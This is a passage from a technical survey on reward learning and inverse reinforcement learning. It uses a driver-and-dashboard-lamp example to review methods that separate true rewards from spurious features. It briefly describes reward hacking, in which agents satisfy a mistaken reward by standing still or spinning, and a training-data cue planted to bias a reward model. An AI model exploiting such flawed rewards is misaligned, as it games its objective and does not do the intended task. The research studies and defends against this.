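The diagram already contains part of the answer, because it includes a node for the hidden reward and the backdoor condition depends on which variables have arrows into that node. For the driver with three weights, drawing an arrow to the reward from progress but not from the lamp breaks the tie by hand. This is reasonable when the person drawing the diagram knows what the lamp does, but less helpful when nobody is sure which features matter. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that a missing arrow can lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy.

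### Asking why one behavior is better

People who can't draw a causal diagram may still be able to say why they prefer one behavior to another. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collect a short reason with each comparison of two behaviors. Their method, ReCouPLe, learns from preferences, so its results apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

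In their example, a robot should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the judge always prefers the large one. Size and color fit the judgments equally well, just as progress and the lamp fit the driver's choices. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the relevant feature.

ReCouPLe represents each behavior $\tau$ by a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$, which a network learns to produce. A language model with fixed weights converts the task description into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$, both of the same length as $\phi(\tau)$. The reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. The method then splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

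$$\phi_\parallel(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

The two parts contribute $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$ to the reward. The first loss trains $r_\parallel$ to explain the judgment by itself under the Bradley-Terry model. In the stricter version of ReCouPLe, a second loss pushes $r_\perp$ to be equal for the two behaviors. A looser version requires only that the difference in $r_\parallel$ be larger than the difference in $r_\perp$. A third loss keeps $r_\parallel$ from accounting for the whole reward.

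Suppose two numbers describe each option, the first tracking size and the second redness, with $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$. Early in training, picking up the large red box might have $\phi=(2,3)$ and the small blue box $\phi=(1,0)$. The rewards are 3.4 and 0.8, so the model predicts the judgment with a probability of 93%. But 1.8 of the difference of 2.6 comes from redness. If the colors are swapped, the large blue box has $\phi=(2,0)$ and a reward of 1.6, while the small red box has $\phi=(1,3)$ and wrongly gets the higher reward, 2.6. An ordinary preference learner would change little, because its predictions are already good. ReCouPLe counts only the 0.8 that comes from size, which predicts the judgment with a probability of 69%, and it penalizes the 1.8. Training therefore increases the weight on size and removes the weight on color.

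### Swapped colors and a new task

In the experiments, the robot always had to handle the larger of two cubes on a simulated table. In training, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing. The test swapped the colors. Each reward model in the table below learned from camera images, and its score is the percentage of test pairs it ranked correctly (chance is 50%).

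| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, preferences only | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Four tasks, preferences only | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra loss | 80.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |

A model trained only on the pulling task was wrong on almost 95% of the swapped pairs, which strongly suggests that it ranked the cubes by color. Training on all four tasks greatly reduced the error even without reasons, presumably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Ovinnikov and colleagues hope to find this kind of variation among experts. Adding reasons removed most of the remaining error.

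ReCouPLe's gains were smaller and less consistent when it used numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. After training on two tasks, it ranked 82% of the swapped picking pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a model trained on picking alone. That matches the paper's claim of up to 1.5 times the accuracy. With four tasks, however, it did slightly worse on pulling than plain preference learning did. ReCouPLe still scored 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, so a judge need not explain every choice.

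A separate experiment tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. The reward models learned from pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, and were then tested on picking and placing with no wall. ReCouPLe ranked 63% to 66% of the test pairs correctly, while both baselines reached about 55%. Hwang and colleagues report that policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks. A reward model with 66% accuracy could still have many errors, but these policies had less opportunity to exploit them than the spinning arm in Reacher did, because they learned from a fixed collection of recorded behavior that the reward model had scored.

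The judges in all these experiments were programs. In the cube tasks, the program always gave the same reason, that the cube is larger, which the task description also mentioned. In the transfer experiment, the program drew each reason from the components of the true reward, favoring those that contributed most to the difference between the two behaviors. Reasons given by people will be less reliable. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they may also be expensive to collect.

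Using reasons with demonstrations would be harder because a driver who explains an action may name only its cause, while a judge who explains a preference says what makes one outcome better. "I braked because the car ahead braked" is true, but a reward based on that reason would assign value to the other car's brake lights. The driver would have to explain what braking was meant to achieve. The instructions in Masked IRL, such as to stay away from the laptop, avoid this problem because they describe the goal.

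### Splitting a language model's reward without being told how

The same difficulty arises in reward models for language models, but there are many more possible irrelevant features, so listing them or asking for reasons is less practical. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes CausalRM, which tries to separate them from the relevant features automatically. This evidence also comes from preferences rather than demonstrations.

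CausalRM divides the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into two parts, which the paper calls causal and non-causal. Only the causal part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information that part carries. A second predictor learns to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. A final loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, so that the network can't discard information.

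On unfamiliar test sets, CausalRM ranked 85.6% of pairs of mathematical answers correctly, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. In a more direct test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in training and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

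The names of the two parts are too strong, because the training losses sort features by whether they predict the preference, not by whether they cause it. In the altered data the added phrase predicts the preference very well, so by this standard it belongs in the "causal" part. The limit on information may explain much of the robustness, since an earlier method with the limit but not the split lost only 4.0 points. The limit favors features that predict preferences efficiently, which will often exclude a crude cue like a stock phrase. It would not help with the dashboard light, which fits the driver's choices exactly as well as progress does and takes no more information to represent.

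## Interventions that tell candidate rewards apart

As long as braking always lights the dashboard lamp, no training penalty can distinguish a driver who wants to make progress from one who wants the lamp to stay off. Telling them apart takes an experiment. De Haan and colleagues chose among cloned policies either by running them and recording the return or by asking the expert what to do. Only asking the expert carries over to inferring rewards, because the return is computed from the reward, which is unknown in that setting.

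Comparing the candidates by running them requires the true return, which the learner is trying to infer. The learned reward can't replace it, because it can give its highest scores to failures like the spinning arm in Reacher.

The learner can question the expert without observing any return, but separating candidate rewards takes different questions from separating candidate policies. For policies, the learner asks about situations in which they prescribe different actions. In a car with a working bulb, however, the lamp reward and the progress reward lead to the same driving in every situation, so asking about a new situation can't separate them. The experimenter has to change the effects of the driver's actions.

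### Disconnecting the bulb

The recordings of the driver with three weights ($m$ for progress, $l$ for a lit lamp and $c$ for going toward a pedestrian) determine only that $m-l=2.94$ and $c=5.89$. Suppose an experimenter disconnects the bulb, tells the driver, and watches the driver on a clear road. A driver who cares about progress and not the lamp ($m=2.94$, $l=0$) would still go 95% of the time, while one who only wants to keep the lamp off ($m=0$, $l=-2.94$) would go 50% of the time.

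Each decision to go therefore favors the progress reward by 0.95 to 0.50. Ten in a row favor it by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{10}\approx 613$$

to 1. A driver who cares about progress has a 60% chance of going ten times in a row. If the driver brakes once in the ten decisions, the odds fall to about 32 to 1, because braking on a clear road is ten times as likely under the lamp reward.

Other pairs of $m$ and $l$ also fit the original recordings. The table shows how many times more likely each result is under the progress reward than under three alternatives, all with the bulb disconnected.

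| Alternative reward | Ten decisions to go on a clear road | Ten decisions to brake at a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| $m=1.47$, $l=-1.47$ | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| $m=0$, $l=-2.94$ | 613 | 0.6 |
| $m=5.89$, $l=2.94$ | 0.6 | 613 |

The last alternative is the one that leads to driving at pedestrians, yet ten observations of the driver going on a clear road are no evidence against it. A longer test on a clear road would eventually rule it out, since it predicts going 99.7% of the time instead of 95%, but reaching odds of 100 to 1 against it would take about 47 decisions on average. With a pedestrian ahead, preferably a dummy, it would take about nine. The best experiment depends on which rewards are still in doubt.

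None of this works if the driver doesn't know about the bulb, because the driver would go 95% of the time on a clear road under every candidate. The learner could infer nothing about the lamp from those decisions. The result is worse if the learner wrongly assumes that the driver knows. A driver who only wants to keep the lamp off would probably go as usual, and the learner would count ten decisions to go as 613-to-1 evidence for progress.

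### One person, many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how many demonstrations a learner needs to find a reward when it can change the task. A person does a series of tasks, each with its own reward that the learner knows, such as a reward for completing a parallel parking maneuver. The person adds a private reward that stays the same in every task, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The learner tries to infer this private reward, which assigns a value to each state.

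If the learner can design the tasks freely, it can find the person's private value for each state by binary search. One reference state has value 0. From any other state, the person can either stay there or move permanently to the reference state. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person stays if the private value plus this adjustment is greater than zero. Each choice halves the range of possible values. Because a demonstration in this setting reveals the person's choice in every state, the learner can search all the states at once. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

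A version for the lamp could use a parked car with a switch that turns the lamp on. The experimenter pays or charges the driver a known amount for leaving the lamp on, and looks for the amount at which the driver's choice changes. For a driver who doesn't care about the lamp, that amount is zero. This is safe, but it assumes the lamp is worth the same to the driver in a parked car as in traffic.

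The experimenter couldn't get the same answer by offering bonuses in a moving car with a working bulb. Amin and colleagues point out that if some weighted sum of the features is the same for every policy, the learner may never recover the reward in that direction. In this car, progress and lit lamps always add up to the number of decisions, so bonuses would reveal $m-l$ more precisely, but not $m$ or $l$ separately.

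In a second version of the problem, the learner has no say over the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the policy would lose more than a tolerated amount $\epsilon$. This brings back a weak form of policy execution, with a yes or no from the person in place of a numerical return. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains every set of weights still possible, and acts on the weights at its center. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With $d$ weights between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes $M$ can't exceed

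$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For three weights and a tolerated loss of 0.1, that is about 100 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer mistakes than a constant multiple of $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not how bad they are, and one of the hundred could be driving at a pedestrian. It also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the reward. If every car has a working bulb, the learner may stop making mistakes without learning how much weight the reward gives the lamp, and then make another mistake when a bulb fails.

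These results assume that each demonstration shows the person's whole policy, or at least how often it visits each state. If each demonstration is a single recorded run, the person has to take over from the state where the learner went wrong, because a fresh run from the start might never reach that state. The bound on mistakes then grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

### When two environments are enough

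Amin and colleagues' person always makes the best choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, instead assume a softmax expert and ask how much the expert's exact probabilities reveal. For one environment, they give a formula for every reward that fits. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the expert's policy $\pi$ optimal and makes $v$ its long-run value:

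$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how random the expert is. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints on them, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the reward still has $n$ degrees of freedom.

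A second environment with the same reward can remove that freedom. Any candidate has to fit both experts, so a change to the reward goes unnoticed only if it has the form

$$w(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if this equation forces at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ to be constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both.

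Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action $a$, let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Observing both experts identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if

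$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. There are $2n$ unknowns, one value for each state in each environment, so a rank of $2n - 1$ leaves only the constant undetermined.

The same counting works for the car. The logarithm of the driver's odds of going is $m-l$ on a clear road and $m-l-c$ at a pedestrian. Disconnecting the bulb adds $m$ and $m-c$. In matrix form, the four measurements are

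$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\1&-1&-1\\1&0&0\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m\\l\\c\end{pmatrix}$$

The top two rows have rank 2, which is too low to determine three weights. All four rows together have rank 3, so the two cars together determine every weight.

Sometimes it is enough for the experts to differ in how much they discount later rewards. Rolland and colleagues show that when two experts face the same transitions but have different discount factors, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank $n-1$. In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from experts with either two discount factors or two levels of noise in their movements.

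Observing both a patient driver and an impatient one would still not determine the value of the lamp, because $m$ and $l$ can rise together without the learner detecting it while the bulb works. The theorems assume that the learner knows what the expert does in every state, but neither driver reaches the state of braking with a dark lamp.

No such experiment can reveal how much an agent values certain features. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward if some variable depends only on its own previous value and not on what the agent does. For example, a driver may love sunshine, but the sun comes out whether the car goes or stops, so no driving decision reveals this preference.

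An agent can learn to act optimally in a new environment even when the demonstrations don't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition, weaker than the one for identifying the reward, under which every reward that fits the observed experts also produces the best policy in the new environment. In a grid with wind, they could never identify the reward, but experts in four environments with different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind conditions.

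Restricting the reward to a few known features also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, short of the required 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, the two environments determined it exactly.

With real data, two environments that differ in principle may still differ too little to tell the rewards apart. Suppose the bulb fails on a random 1% of braking decisions and the driver knows this. The matrix for the car now has full rank, but a driver who only wants to keep the lamp off would go 94.9% of the time on a clear road instead of 95%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take over 200,000 decisions. Cao and colleagues note more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly dependent.

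### Choosing the next environment

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose an informative environment automatically. The learner keeps a probability distribution $P$ over candidate rewards. For each available environment $T$, it finds the policy $\pi$ with the smallest expected loss, measured against what a policy designed for each candidate would earn. It then asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment where even that policy loses the most:

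$$\max_T\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

$V^\pi_{R,T}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the highest return possible.

Suppose the learner gives equal probability to two rewards for the driver. Both have $c=5.89$, but one has $m=2.94$ and $l=0$, and the other has $m=6.94$ and $l=4$. With a working bulb, the same policy is best under both, so the loss is zero and a demonstration would be wasted. With a dead bulb and a pedestrian ahead, going is worth −2.95 under one reward and 1.05 under the other, while braking is worth 0 under both. Braking has the smaller expected loss, half of 1.05, or about 0.53. The method would therefore select this situation for a demonstration.

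This criterion ignores uncertainty that would never affect the choice of policy. It also tends to avoid impossible environments, because even the best policy gains nothing there, so no other policy can fall far short of it.

The first test used a maze with three goals and patches of lava, in which the learner could add or move obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations revealed nothing about the other two. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes that the learner chose, the inferred reward showed all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

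For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Their version learns one reward for all environments and a separate shaping term for each. The expert next demonstrates in the environment where this shared reward performs worst compared with rewards learned from each earlier environment alone. They gave every method 50 demonstrations, then trained new policies on the inferred rewards in ten environments where the expert had never demonstrated. In the table, the expert scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

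| Source of the demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by the method | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| One environment, behavioral cloning | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

Random variation accounts for the whole improvement in Hopper and HalfCheetah. Choosing the environments seems to have helped in the maze and in Swimmer, but the margins of error are wide, so the evidence for varying the environment is stronger than the evidence for this way of choosing it. In the maze, more demonstrations from a single environment did not significantly improve the inferred reward, but adding new environments raised performance until it leveled off at about 65% of the expert's after 25 demonstrations.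 In Swimmer, a cloned policy beat every inferred reward, so altering the environment doesn't always make copying fail.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee. The method measures how sensitive the best softmax policy is to each possible change in the reward. In the working car, demonstrations give no information about a change that raises $m$ and $l$ together. With a dead bulb, each decision on a clear road gives $0.95\times0.05\approx0.05$ units of information about $m$. After 100 decisions, the standard error of $m$ would be about 0.46.

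Villin and colleagues' method first visits each available environment in turn, because a poor early estimate of the reward can't identify the informative ones. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would add the most to what the learner already has. After $n$ rounds, the worst loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. They report that the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is.

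Choosing queries by information rather than by loss has also worked on a small scale when the learner requests full trajectories. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less uncertainty about the reward and better policies, but calls the study preliminary and uses only artificial grids and artificial demonstrations.

### Choosing comparisons and editing answers

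Preference-based learning uses similar ideas, but its results apply to demonstrations only by analogy. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid tasks with a misleading cue much like the dashboard lamp. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A good run goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success. An agent that learns to seek calm water can therefore satisfy its mistaken reward by standing still, without reaching the goal.

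Their method, IMPEC, starts from a fixed collection of runs. It picks the run whose place in the ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and a judge then places that run by comparing it with runs already ranked. Each placement implies a preference between the new run and every other ranked run. In the plain version of the water task, the average return rose from 12.9 with standard preference learning to 18.1, and in a version with lava it rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Every method performed poorly on a task of finding the right door. Each method had only five training runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

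Two other methods that choose comparisons were often no better than standard preference learning, so actively choosing comparisons isn't enough by itself. IMPEC is also limited to runs that already exist. If the water is calm only at the goal in every run, no ranking can show that calm water is irrelevant. Tien and colleagues did generate new runs, over fifty rounds of fresh preferences, but their policies still performed poorly. Their robot tasks are much more complex than IMPEC's grid tasks, so IMPEC's gains may not carry over to them.

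When the behavior is text, an experimenter can edit the outcome directly. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on each original and its rewrite, with the better version marked as preferred.

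An edit may also change something irrelevant, as when a clearer answer is also longer. The method therefore pairs the same answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied, since neither answers it. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences in length or style without anyone listing them. Srivastava and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4% (they also give 4.5%), with larger gains on safety and reasoning.

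The dead bulb also changes a single attribute, since the driver still brakes but the lamp stays dark. But the driver's response could contradict what the experimenter expects, whereas the labels on the edited answers follow from the language model's list. If the list omits something that people value, the edits won't reveal it. The method is therefore better for teaching a reward model known standards than for finding out what someone wants.

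### Costs, misunderstandings and untested features

Altering an environment makes sense when it is easier than collecting another demonstration. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's weight or starting position but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Computing time also matters, because in Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of AIRL, the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

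Safety limits the choice of experiments more severely. Disconnecting a dashboard lamp is harmless, but disconnecting the rear brake lights would endanger other people. The most informative test may also be the most dangerous, as with the pedestrian and the dead bulb. A simulator avoids the danger, but a driver who knows that nobody can get hurt may drive differently, and the learner would then infer the wrong penalty for hitting someone.

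An expert can also misunderstand the altered environment. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the driver didn't take in the news about the bulb. Ten decisions to go on a clear road then favor progress over the lamp by

$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.2\times0.95^{10}+0.8\times0.50^{10}}\approx 5$$

to 1, instead of 613 to 1. More decisions to go would hardly help. The odds can never exceed 5 to 1, because a driver who wants to keep the lamp off but believes the bulb works would go just as often. It would be more useful to let the driver brake a few times and see the lamp stay dark, or to ask what the driver expects it to do.

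The theory mostly assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines, before the learner sees any data, how much it can gain from each kind of feedback, but only if the learner already knows how the expert's behavior depends on the reward. Villin and colleagues allow for imperfect experts, but this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short. Kim and colleagues let each demonstrator fall short by up to a stated limit, so a learner could in principle set a looser limit for a driver in an unfamiliar car. But their theory keeps the environment fixed, and a limit loose enough to cover the driver's confusion might also admit the rewards that the experiment was meant to exclude.

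Finally, an experiment can separate two candidate rewards only if it varies something that distinguishes them. Braking also makes the front of the car dip, which some drivers may dislike. With the bulb disconnected, the car still dips at every stop, so the learner can't tell a wish to make progress from a wish to avoid dipping. Separating them would take a car with stiffer suspension, and the experimenter would have to think of that test. Villin and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. For environments outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

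Random variation can sometimes break a correlation nobody had noticed, so it helps to include some random environments along with the chosen ones. Even then, the reward model needs an input that represents the feature involved. If it has no measurement of how far the car dips, a driver who brakes more often in the stiffer car will appear to care less about progress.
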